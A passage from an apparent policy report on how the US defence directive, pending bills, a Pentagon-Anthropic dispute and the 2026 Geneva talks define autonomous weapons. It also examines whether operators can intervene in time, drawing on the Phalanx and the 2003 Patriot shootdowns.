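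The requirement is for judgement, not manual control. A second Congressional Research Service briefing, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), explains that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. All the judgement can therefore come before activation. For the missile sent to search the valley, a person would decide how large an area to search and for how long, and consider whether buses or farm vehicles use the same road.

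There is a good case for leaving the phrase open, because shooting down a missile seconds from a ship and attacking a vehicle in a town call for different levels of human involvement. But an open standard has no minimum. Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. It is hard to see how an outsider could show that an approved weapon violates it.

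The directive's more specific requirements probably constrain designers more than the phrase does. The interface must make clear to trained operators which actions they must perform and which the weapon will perform. The armed forces must certify that operators know the weapon's limits. The weapon must finish within the intended time and area, or else stop or request operator input, and testers can measure whether it does.

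### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber capabilities;
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone;
- unguided munitions;
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire;
- mines and unexploded ordnance;
- systems that are not weapon systems.

Some of these exclusions remove only things that nobody would call autonomous, such as an unguided bomb. But experts disagree about whether a mine selects its targets, and excluding mines lets the department avoid taking a side in this policy.

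The directive covers non-kinetic force but excludes cyber capabilities. It therefore applies to a jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars, but not to a program that spreads through enemy networks and disables the same radars, even though both select and attack targets without further human input. The directive's last exclusion can also leave out software that proposes or assigns targets but is not part of a weapon, which is why CSIS wants the definition to cover command software.

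### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 revision made the directive longer but not much stricter. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with additions including the ethical principles, the flowchart and the working group, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The article also quoted Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 introduction to autonomy in weapons and by then headed the Pentagon office that handles the policy, as calling the revision "not a major policy change".

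The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, referred to intervention by "a human operator", and the 2023 version refers to "an operator". The meaning is the same, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Software therefore cannot be the operator, and a weapon does not stop counting as autonomous because another machine commands it.

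The 2012 directive required designers to ensure that, if communications failed or deteriorated, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not select and engage targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons omits this requirement.

The omission matters less than it may seem, because a drone designed to find its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and so needs senior review under the 2023 text, even if its designer calls it semi-autonomous. The 2023 directive also still requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the commander's limits to end the attack or get further input. A drone without a link cannot get input, so it must end the attack. But if the limits are wide, such as a whole valley for two hours, a drone can lose its link and keep searching for targets without exceeding them.

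The 2023 text dropped a rule that an engineer could check directly by cutting the drone's communications link and watching what it did. If a software fault makes a semi-autonomous drone choose new targets, the text treats that as a failure. It requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which it says does not mean the lowest possible risk.

### The dispute with Anthropic and the new targeting doctrine

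In early 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon had asked its AI suppliers to permit the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

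The directive has no class called "fully autonomous". If the term meant everything the directive calls autonomous, Anthropic's refusal would extend to supervised guns that defend ships. If it meant only weapons with the human out of the loop, which is how the Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy", the refusal would not cover a supervised weapon, even one that picked its own targets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, justified the refusal by saying that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons. That concern also applies to supervised weapons, unless the supervisor can catch the errors. The Pentagon could not have answered the company by citing "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the phrase does not guarantee a human in the loop. At the time, no advanced commercial model was publicly known to be running inside an American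 autonomous weapon.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 uses different language, saying that AI "initiates" actions and humans monitor them. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new chapter on the future of targeting predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The chapter also refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says that unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed, but it does not supply them.

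The directive does not forbid anything in the doctrine. If AI starts an attack and a human only monitors it, the directive classes the weapon as autonomous, and as operator-supervised if the human can end the attack in time. The weapon would need senior review unless it served one of the exempt purposes. In the Pentagon's reply to Bloomberg, an official stated that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Under the directive, the Phalanx does so in automatic mode, so the statement is accurate only if the gun does not count as AI.

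### NSPM-11 and the missing update

In NSPM-11, a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House ordered an update of the directive. The update must respect the chain of command, keep up with AI and fit the memorandum's general policy that every AI system the national security agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum does not define autonomous weapons or require the Pentagon to change the test of whether a weapon needs an operator after activation.

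The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". This is closer to the override test than to the need test, since it concerns what people can do once a system is running. It is also looser than the directive's standard for supervised weapons, because it does not specify who must be able to act or require them to act before serious damage occurs. Engineers who studied a bad strike and corrected the software a week later would arguably have taken corrective action. If the Pentagon copied this definition into the directive, every AI-enabled weapon would have to be controllable, but an operator might still be unable to stop a particular attack.

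The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that kept a remote off switch would therefore be a problem for the government, even though the system would pass the override test.

The Pentagon had published no update by early December 2026. It may have missed the September deadline, or it may have finished a text without releasing it, just as it approved the April targeting doctrine without announcing it. By law the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, but this duty does not include publishing the new text. Any account of changed definitions would be guesswork for now.

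### Congress and the word "or"

Some members of Congress want to put the rules into law, where the Pentagon could not change them on its own. Senator Adam Schiff introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June 2026. The bill counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further input from a human operator or any contact with one. Like the directive, it includes weapons that a supervisor can override.

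Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous only if it both selects and engages targets, but the "or" in the bill means that identifying, selecting or engaging a target would each be enough. If an operator fires a missile with an AI-based seeker at one chosen tank, the missile engages the tank without further help, so it meets the bill's definition of an autonomous weapon. It also meets the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because an operator selected the tank. The bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they lack the *capability* to function as autonomous ones, so on a literal reading this missile would need the review. The drafters probably did not intend that, since their list of things a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself includes identifying potential targets. The effect is limited to weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets,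 or for similar purposes, and would not affect older homing missiles that don't use AI.

The bill is stricter than the directive in other respects too:

- It brings back the 2012 rule on lost communications and extends it to autonomous weapons. An unmanned weapon that lost its link could not attack targets that no operator had selected, which would rule out an American equivalent of Russia's V2U.
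- Supervised defensive weapons would need senior review if they covered densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.
- A designated commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", where the directive asks only for appropriate judgement.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence policy bill, finished on 10 June, has got further. Liang reports that its sections on autonomy largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), as that bill is titled, lists among its stated purposes a policy on "maximizing autonomy" as well as requirements for review. The committee's draft would turn the existing review into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require systems to allow human supervision and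 include a way to intervene or terminate.

That addition could change more than Schiff's "or". At present, the ability to stop a weapon determines only whether it belongs to the supervised subclass and can use the exemptions for defence. The committee's text would require that ability in all the weapons the text covers, and a drone like the Harpy, which its operator cannot call back, would have difficulty meeting the requirement. The House committee's version is less detailed and mainly requires the Pentagon to update the directive. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

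## The Geneva talks: how states draw the line

The states that meet in Geneva, like the Pentagon, classify weapons mainly by the need test. Their version of the test, in paragraph 25 of the final report of the convention's expert group, in substance describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The 128 member states adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

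Diplomats call this a characterisation rather than a definition because it is a working description that binds nobody. Subparagraph (a), which caused much of the argument, deals with how much people can decide in advance before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. Subparagraph (b) keeps a weapon in scope even if people can use it without killing anyone. Subparagraph (c) leaves states free to change the description later.

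The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated an interpretation of the text for the record hours before the adoption. His statement appears in a United Nations transcript made with speech-recognition software. The table compares the text, as the chair explained it, with the two main earlier drafts.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the system and its tasks | "can" identify, select and engage | "can" identify, select and engage | "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging |
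| People set the criteria for targets | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| People choose the targets themselves | No rule | Out of scope if they determine "the specific target or group of targets" | Out of scope, but a group must be a "specific" one that they have determined themselves |

### Identifying, selecting and engaging

In May 2025, the chair cut the verb "identify" from the text, leaving "select and engage", on the reasoning that a system can hardly select a target without identifying it. Many delegations liked the shorter version because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identifying and selecting are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them blurred the boundary with weapons the group had never meant to discuss. The verb returned in December. Sari notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed restoring it, although the ICRC had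 itself treated identification as part of selection ten years earlier.

Suppose analysts confirm that forty vehicles scattered over a province are enemy tanks, then send the list to an artillery system that selects by itself which ones to hit. The May 2025 wording covers the system because it selects and engages targets, but the December wording arguably does not, because people identified them. Sari doubts that such cases matter much, since people who have confirmed every vehicle have in effect already chosen the targets. The verb "identify" also gives states another reason to exclude the simple contact mine, which goes off when something touches it, without comparing that object to a stored profile.

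States never agreed on what "identify" means. Sari finds five senses in the group's records:

- detecting that something is there;
- recognising the one target that a person has already chosen;
- matching an object against a stored profile;
- building that profile before the weapon is switched on;
- judging that an object is a lawful military target.

The Harpy matches radar signals against its library, but it makes no legal judgement. If "identify" meant making a legal judgement, the characterisation would cover hardly any existing machine. In September 2025 the group discussed a definition based on scanning an area and matching what the system finds against a profile. The December draft left that definition out, but most of the discussion still assumes that "identify" means matching.

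The choice between "and" and "or" has larger effects. In 2019 the group agreed on wording about autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target". Taken literally, this wording covers a homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft, because the missile engages the target by itself. Senator Schiff's bill has the same problem. An August 2024 draft joined the terms with "and" but added systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks". That addition could have covered Project Maven, the Pentagon program that labels objects in video and satellite images for human analysts.

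By November 2024, the text no longer included the support clause. That month's version, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (2025), covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage a target". A system had to engage a target by itself and also identify it, select it, or both. This excluded Maven, which does not attack targets. Since December 2025, the text has required a system to identify, select and engage a target by itself.

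With "and", a weapon leaves the category as soon as a person performs any one of the tasks. Iron Dome leaves it, because an operator approves each interception. States that wanted "or" saw a loophole here, since a designer could take almost any weapon out of scope by adding a person who approves whatever the machine proposes. Their opponents feared that "or" would catch weapons that armed forces already use lawfully. (In 2025 they cited the 2019 conclusion as a precedent for "and", though it reads "or".)

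Sari accepts that the loophole is a concern but thinks "or" is the wrong remedy. People who do all the identifying or all the selecting have more or less chosen the targets, and the text excludes such cases anyway. Sari would go back to "select and engage", read "select" broadly, and ask which parts of the selection the machine performs after activation. That would make it easier to classify weapons whose operators actually share the work with the machine. Neither this approach nor the choice of conjunction would distinguish a considered approval from a reflexive one.

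### Whose intervention, and in what

The December draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), required that no human operator intervene "in the execution of these tasks". The June draft omitted those words and required only that there be no "intervention by a human operating the system".

The difference matters for an armed drone that a pilot steers by remote control while onboard software finds targets and fires at them. Under the December wording the drone is in scope, because steering is not part of identifying, selecting or engaging targets. Under the June wording its owner could argue that it is out of scope because a human operates it and intervenes all the time. That argument is strained, since the June sentence is still about those three tasks, but the longer December wording ruled it out.

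The term for the person involved also changed, from "human user" in the November 2024 text to "human operator" in the December 2025 text. A commander who orders an attack uses a weapon without operating it. For example, staff officers at a headquarters might choose a particular bridge as the target for a cruise missile whose seeker can recognise it, while the crew that launches the missile may know only the coordinates. If only the operator's part counts, it seems that no relevant person chose the bridge, and the missile comes into scope.

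The June draft took it out again but did not go back to "user". Its exclusion applies when "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" choose the targets, and those personnel include the staff officers. The American directive is narrower on this point, because it classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous only if an *operator* has selected the target.

### Criteria and chosen targets

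Under subparagraph (a), a weapon is not excluded from the category merely because people set the parameters of its targets. This clause keeps the Harpy in scope. Without it, the owner could argue that people selected the targets when they compiled the library of radar signals. The clause also rules out a similar argument that Britain made in 2018, which was that the Phalanx gun detects targets within parameters its controller specifies but does not select them by its own reasoning.

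When the group met in March 2026, some delegations complained that the clause was too broad, since people also set parameters for homing missiles and other fire-and-forget weapons. A sentence added on 5 March excluded systems whose targets people choose, and in June it reached the form shown in the table. A homing missile fired at one chosen aircraft is therefore out of scope.

The phrase "group of targets" was ambiguous, because in ordinary speech all the tanks of one model are a group. By September the text referred to a "specific group", and the chair recorded that this means a group that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people name only a category and the system decides which of its members to attack, the system stays in scope. This is very close to the American rule on specific target groups. In the valley road example, the missile fired at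 the column of six tanks is out of scope, while an identical missile sent to search for any tank of that model is in scope.

In the debate of 1 September, Norway applied the wording to more cases, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In Norway's understanding, the exclusion covers a single vehicle with a known licence plate, or a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. It does not cover three known enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, because they have no common identity in space and time. On this reading, the forty scattered tanks are not a specific group either, but a row of parked bombers is. Drones like those of Operation Spiderweb would therefore fall outside the characterisation even if their software chose the individual aircraft.

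Norway was explaining its own understanding, and the chair's recorded interpretation is less detailed, so a state could still try to treat three scattered fighters as one group.

States also argued about timing. At the start of the last session, the chair had proposed that a weapon should fall outside the category only if people determine both the target and "the moment of engagement". For example, an army might send a drone to kill one identified officer whenever he next appears within three days. A person has chosen the target, but nobody knows whether the officer will be alone on a road or in a crowded market. This drone falls within the category only if the timing condition is included.

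Israel wanted to delete the condition, arguing that the critical human judgement is complete once a person has chosen the target. China said the condition would cover many weapons that are not autonomous, because armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War and their operators never know the moment of engagement. Singapore objected to the verb "determine", arguing that a state can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but never determine them, because the weather changes and the enemy moves. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States suggested "timing of attack".

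The chair's closing interpretation addressed who determines the targets but did not mention timing. If the timing condition no longer applies, the characterisation does not cover the waiting drone. That result is uncomfortable because Israel's argument establishes that a person chose the victim, but not that anyone considered who else would be there. The risk to bystanders is a large part of why people worry about these weapons.

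### Capability and lethal force

Israel also preferred to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage, which ties them more closely to the system's purpose. Britain and several others wanted to keep "can", and the final wording, "is capable of", follows their preference. The chair recorded that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter, and that the group had considered proposals based on these criteria but had not adopted them.

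Paragraph 25 is therefore closer to Crootof's view than to the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, which depends on intended use. The Altius drone's reported ability to carry out whole missions alone puts it within paragraph 25. But the exclusion in subparagraph (a) depends on what people do in a particular attack, so the drone is excluded when its operator picks out one vehicle, but not when the operator leaves the choice to the software. Lawyers who review a weapon before its first use have no attack to examine, so they would presumably have to judge it by capability alone.

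The chair's proposal would have added "with lethal force" after "engage a target". Israel, Japan and Greece supported this. Belgium feared that the wording would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and Norway and Canada preferred Switzerland's alternative, "with force". Stop Killer Robots has long wanted "lethal" removed from the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", arguing that lethality is an effect and not a characteristic of a weapon.

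Under subparagraph (b), a weapon that destroys a radar and hurts nobody can still be in scope. The chair added that the manner of engagement also depends on what the system is capable of. A system that can kill should therefore count even if its owner uses it only against equipment. A jammer that picks out radars by itself is harder to classify, because it may not use "force" in the sense the delegations had in mind.

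### The higher thresholds of China, France and Britain

Some governments used to set the threshold much higher. China's position paper of 2018 gave five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it carries enough of a payload to kill;
- no human intervenes in it or controls it during the entire process of carrying out its task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
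- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The list combines the need test with the no-termination test and adds further conditions. In a second paper, from 2022, China applied the same list to what it called "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It put weapons that people can suspend at any time in a separate, "acceptable" class, even if they are highly autonomous.

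France's early definition of an autonomous weapon excluded any weapon with a link to the chain of command. Under Britain's definition, an autonomous machine had to understand "higher-level intent", which meant grasping what a commander wanted to achieve and working out how to do it. A research text for the US Congress, now in the National Security Archive, summed up the British threshold as human-level cognition.

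A recent report from Ukraine shows how little these definitions cover. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar, probably in mid-2024. Once someone switched the mode on, the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, the drones plainly fall within paragraph 25, unless someone had selected those particular soldiers beforehand.

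Under the Chinese list, the same drones are not lethal autonomous weapons if anyone could have recalled them, if they distinguished soldiers from other people, or if they learned nothing in flight. The French definition excludes them because they remained under a chain of command, and the British one because a program that recognises soldiers does not understand what its commander is trying to achieve. Critics object that a government can call for a ban on autonomous weapons defined this way without giving up anything it owns or plans to build. The Chinese definition is also weak because it covers only weapons that kill regardless of their target, which are already unlawful.

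Defenders of the narrow definition reply that a ban is the most severe rule and should cover only what is unacceptable. Navies will not give up guns that protect their crews from missiles, and few of the states that matter would sign a ban that included those guns. This is a fair argument about bans, but it fails if the narrow definition also sets the scope of all other regulation, because no special rules would then cover the Harpy or the "Terminator" drones.

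The Geneva text avoids the problem by separating what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system from what is prohibited. Paragraph 25 covers a broad class of weapons, and the prohibitions apply to only part of it. In the December draft, that part includes weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The Phalanx can therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon system under paragraph 25 and still be legal, which makes the low threshold much easier for states to accept.

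Britain has abandoned its old threshold. Sari recounts that in 2023 it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles on weapons that "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets". France has kept its threshold, but for a different purpose. In 2022, it and other European states proposed to ban systems completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the others. After the expert group adopted its report in September 2026, France's delegate welcomed this two-part approach in the text, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

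China's position is less settled. It joined the consensus on a characterisation that does not require a weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn. But subparagraph (c) lets any state return to the question, and China could draw on the conditions listed in the 2022 paper if the talks turned to what a treaty should prohibit. China may also want a treaty to cover only the use of these weapons, which would leave states free to develop and stockpile them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed China, with the qualification "on use only", among 40 countries that favoured new law.

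### Sensors that trigger force

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch favour strict rules and define autonomous weapons broadly. *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)*, a set of slides by Peys (2025), defines them in almost the same words the ICRC has used since 2021. After a person activates it, the weapon starts a strike by itself in response to sensor information and based on a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. Human Rights Watch has likewise described these weapons as applying force based on sensor processing rather than human input.

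Both descriptions are versions of the need test, but they focus on what sets off the attack. A person's command sets off a remotely piloted drone's attack, while a radar signal sets off a Harpy's. Applying these descriptions doesn't require deciding whether a machine "selects" in any demanding sense, which experts dispute in the case of mines. Read literally, they include a simple mine, since its fuse is a sensor and its profile is anything heavy enough to set it off. They exclude a homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft, because its user picked the specific target.

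A definition broad enough to include mines is harder to agree on in Geneva. The convention already has a protocol on mines and booby-traps, and the expert group has treated those weapons as adequately covered. States that own mines have little reason to accept a second set of rules for them.

In August 2026, the ICRC supported paragraph 25 as it then stood rather than insisting on its own wording. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the paragraph "a workable and principled definition" and urged states not to narrow it. The ICRC instead used the idea of a sensor trigger in a proposed ban. The ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used so that "the presence, proximity or contact" of people triggers them, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words come from the legal definition of a mine.

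The paper's main reason for the ban is that wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon set to attack people would not put these soldiers at serious risk. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. The ban would cover the reported Ukrainian drones, but not a Phalanx that fires at missiles. It would also cover the gun described in an earlier section that fires at people who approach a fence, which the United States would allow with senior approval. States did not include this ban in the elements they adopted.

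In 2021 Human Rights Watch used another definition, describing killer robots as weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". That wording expresses what the campaigners object to, but it is awkward for classifying weapons. A government that considers its own control meaningful can say that it has no such weapons, so the dispute over control becomes a dispute over the definition. In its comments on the September talks, Human Rights Watch wrote of weapons that act "without human intervention" and treated meaningful human control as something the rules should require.

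### Human judgement and control

Paragraph 25 determines which weapons the other paragraphs cover. Their central demand is human involvement, stated most fully in the December draft: "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law.

The phrase combines "judgement", the word in the American directive, with "control", the word that Austria and the campaigners prefer. Under the directive, people can exercise all of their judgement before the weapon is activated, while "control" suggests a continuing hold over what the weapon does. "Context-appropriate" is as flexible as "appropriate" in the directive. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the same expert group, argued that a computer may perform some functions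 better than a person and that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate.

The argument went on until the end of the last session. On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. Delegations had told him that they saw its four paragraphs on the human role as a package, so he moved them from the public debate to an informal meeting that evening, according to that day's transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

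The term "context-appropriate" seems to have been dropped by the end of the session. The chair, the United States and Türkiye all referred to "control and human judgment" when describing the result. Dropping the term would not make the standard stricter, because it still requires whatever human involvement is needed to comply with the law, which varies with the weapon and where it is used.

The requirement also differs from the override test. A commander might study an area, decide that hostile radars are the only likely emitters there and launch a Harpy. That commander has exercised judgement and has some control over the effects, even though the operator cannot call the drone back. The December draft covered stopping a weapon in a separate measure, which asked for timely deactivation or a mechanism such as self-destruction. Italy's delegate said after the adoption that people exercise judgement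 and control "directly or indirectly", which could include the commander who launches the Harpy.

Türkiye went further and put its reading on the record before the states adopted the report. It declared that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war, and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the text does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Türkiye has a practical interest in the matter because the Kargu-2 is made there.

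Türkiye is surely right about constant control. Paragraph 25 covers weapons because they can work without intervention, so requiring direct control at every moment would amount to banning them all, which the states did not agree to do. Türkiye's claim about legal standards is more important. If the paragraphs add nothing to existing law, a state that already considers its weapons lawful has no reason to change how it uses them. Russia, which holds a similar view, told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance but that each state should decide on the forms and methods of that control.

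Panama regretted that the report lost practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions ethics or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons. The American delegate saw the same paragraphs as a critical advance because they explain why control and human judgement are necessary and how they are related.

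The loss of predictability matters most for judgement that comes before activation, because a commander who will not intervene later relies entirely on a forecast of what the weapon will do. Existing law still requires attackers to limit the effects of their weapons, so a commander cannot lawfully launch one and merely hope that its effects stay limited. But the ICRC had wanted an explicit requirement that the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable, which would have given testers a standard to check weapons against.

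### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with these elements. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting such negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough to start them.

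The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement and that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Participants settled on "develop", though CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the agreed verb as "elaborate". Under either wording, states have moved from formulating elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself, but they have not promised that it will be binding.

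The group will also recommend what legal form the result should take, and a binding protocol is one option. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument "is still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Türkiye had declared in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and under the consensus rule its objection alone could block one.

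Some of the remaining work concerns the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons. The conference's president said the talks would clarify which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. France wants the experts to return to systems that change their own mission parameters, and both France and the United States want them to discuss when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. A software update could let a homing missile search for targets by itself, and the states have not yet agreed on who would have to notice that the missile now counted as an autonomous weapon.

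## Fast systems and broken links: whether an operator can intervene in time

An off switch protects people only if somebody can use it before the damage happens. A supervisor who wants to stop a weapon from making a mistake has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to act and get a command to the weapon, which then has to come to a halt. The time available is the *intervention window*, which runs from the first sign that something is wrong to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any more. The supervisor has a real power to stop the weapon only if:

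time to notice + understand + decide + transmit + halt < intervention window

The override test does not account for how much time an operator has to intervene. A gun with a stop button passes the test whether its crew has a minute or half a second to press it.

### A missile 15 kilometres away

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile at 15 kilometres. The missile arrives in 50 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 18 seconds if it flies at 850. The crew has less time than that to prevent a mistake, because the ship's gun has to fire before the missile arrives. If the gun opens fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away, the crew has about 43 seconds with the slower missile and 15 with the faster one.

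Suppose the computer has mistaken another object for a missile. A supervisor needs 4 seconds to notice that the track looks odd, 8 to work out why, 3 to decide, and 1 for the command to reach the gun and stop it. These 16 seconds fit easily into the longer window if the oddity shows early, but exceed the shorter one by a second. The reaction times are invented, but with any realistic times, a fast enough object would leave the supervisor too little time to intervene.

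An airliner is slower than either missile and would take 52 seconds to cover the same 13 kilometres at 250 metres a second. A crew would therefore have the most time to intervene when the target is an airliner, the aircraft it most wants to spare. But a computer can also track an object that does not exist, and a false track can have any speed.

Stopping the gun is also risky, because if the track is a real missile, a supervisor who halts fire to take a second look may lose the ship. A crew therefore can't stop every time it has doubts, and has to use some of the available time to understand the situation.

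Once the Phalanx starts firing, the crew can only limit the damage. The gun fires 75 rounds a second, so a sailor who takes two seconds to react stops it after 150 rounds, about a tenth of the magazine. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett was in an automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips, to confuse an Iraqi missile. The gun fired a burst at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was hurt. The burst ended almost immediately, so the crew could only have prevented a second one.

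### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, killed three allied airmen in the 2003 Iraq War. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

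Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot, traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions.

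In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The crew fired, and both men on board the aircraft died. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. That is plenty of time to press a button or refrain from pressing one. It was too little to discover what the symbol on the screen stood for, given what the crew had to work with:

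- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq might have.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

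The ministry's inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. More time before firing would have helped even if nobody had understood the mistake. But the crew had trained to engage early, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement when it fired.

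Commanders then tried to add a step by putting launchers on standby, so that a computer in automatic mode could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In early April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to radar interference. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

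The officer's order in effect activated the weapon, because the weapon needed no further human action to attack. The officer either did not know this or had forgotten it. Commanders had intended the standby rule to give people a chance to reconsider, but it instead gave them another way to start an attack by accident.

Central Command's summary describes the error a little differently. According to The Washington Post (2004), the summary found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile. On either account, several groups of people could have objected and none did. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains that nearby Patriot radars could produce false tracks when they followed the same aircraft. Adding supervisors helps little if their screens all show the same false track.

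An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch, reasoning that there was enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew it had engaged an aircraft. Hawley's argument is more convincing, because an abort command is useful only if the operator finds out, in the seconds of the missile's flight, that it is heading for the wrong target.

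### How often the Patriot was wrong

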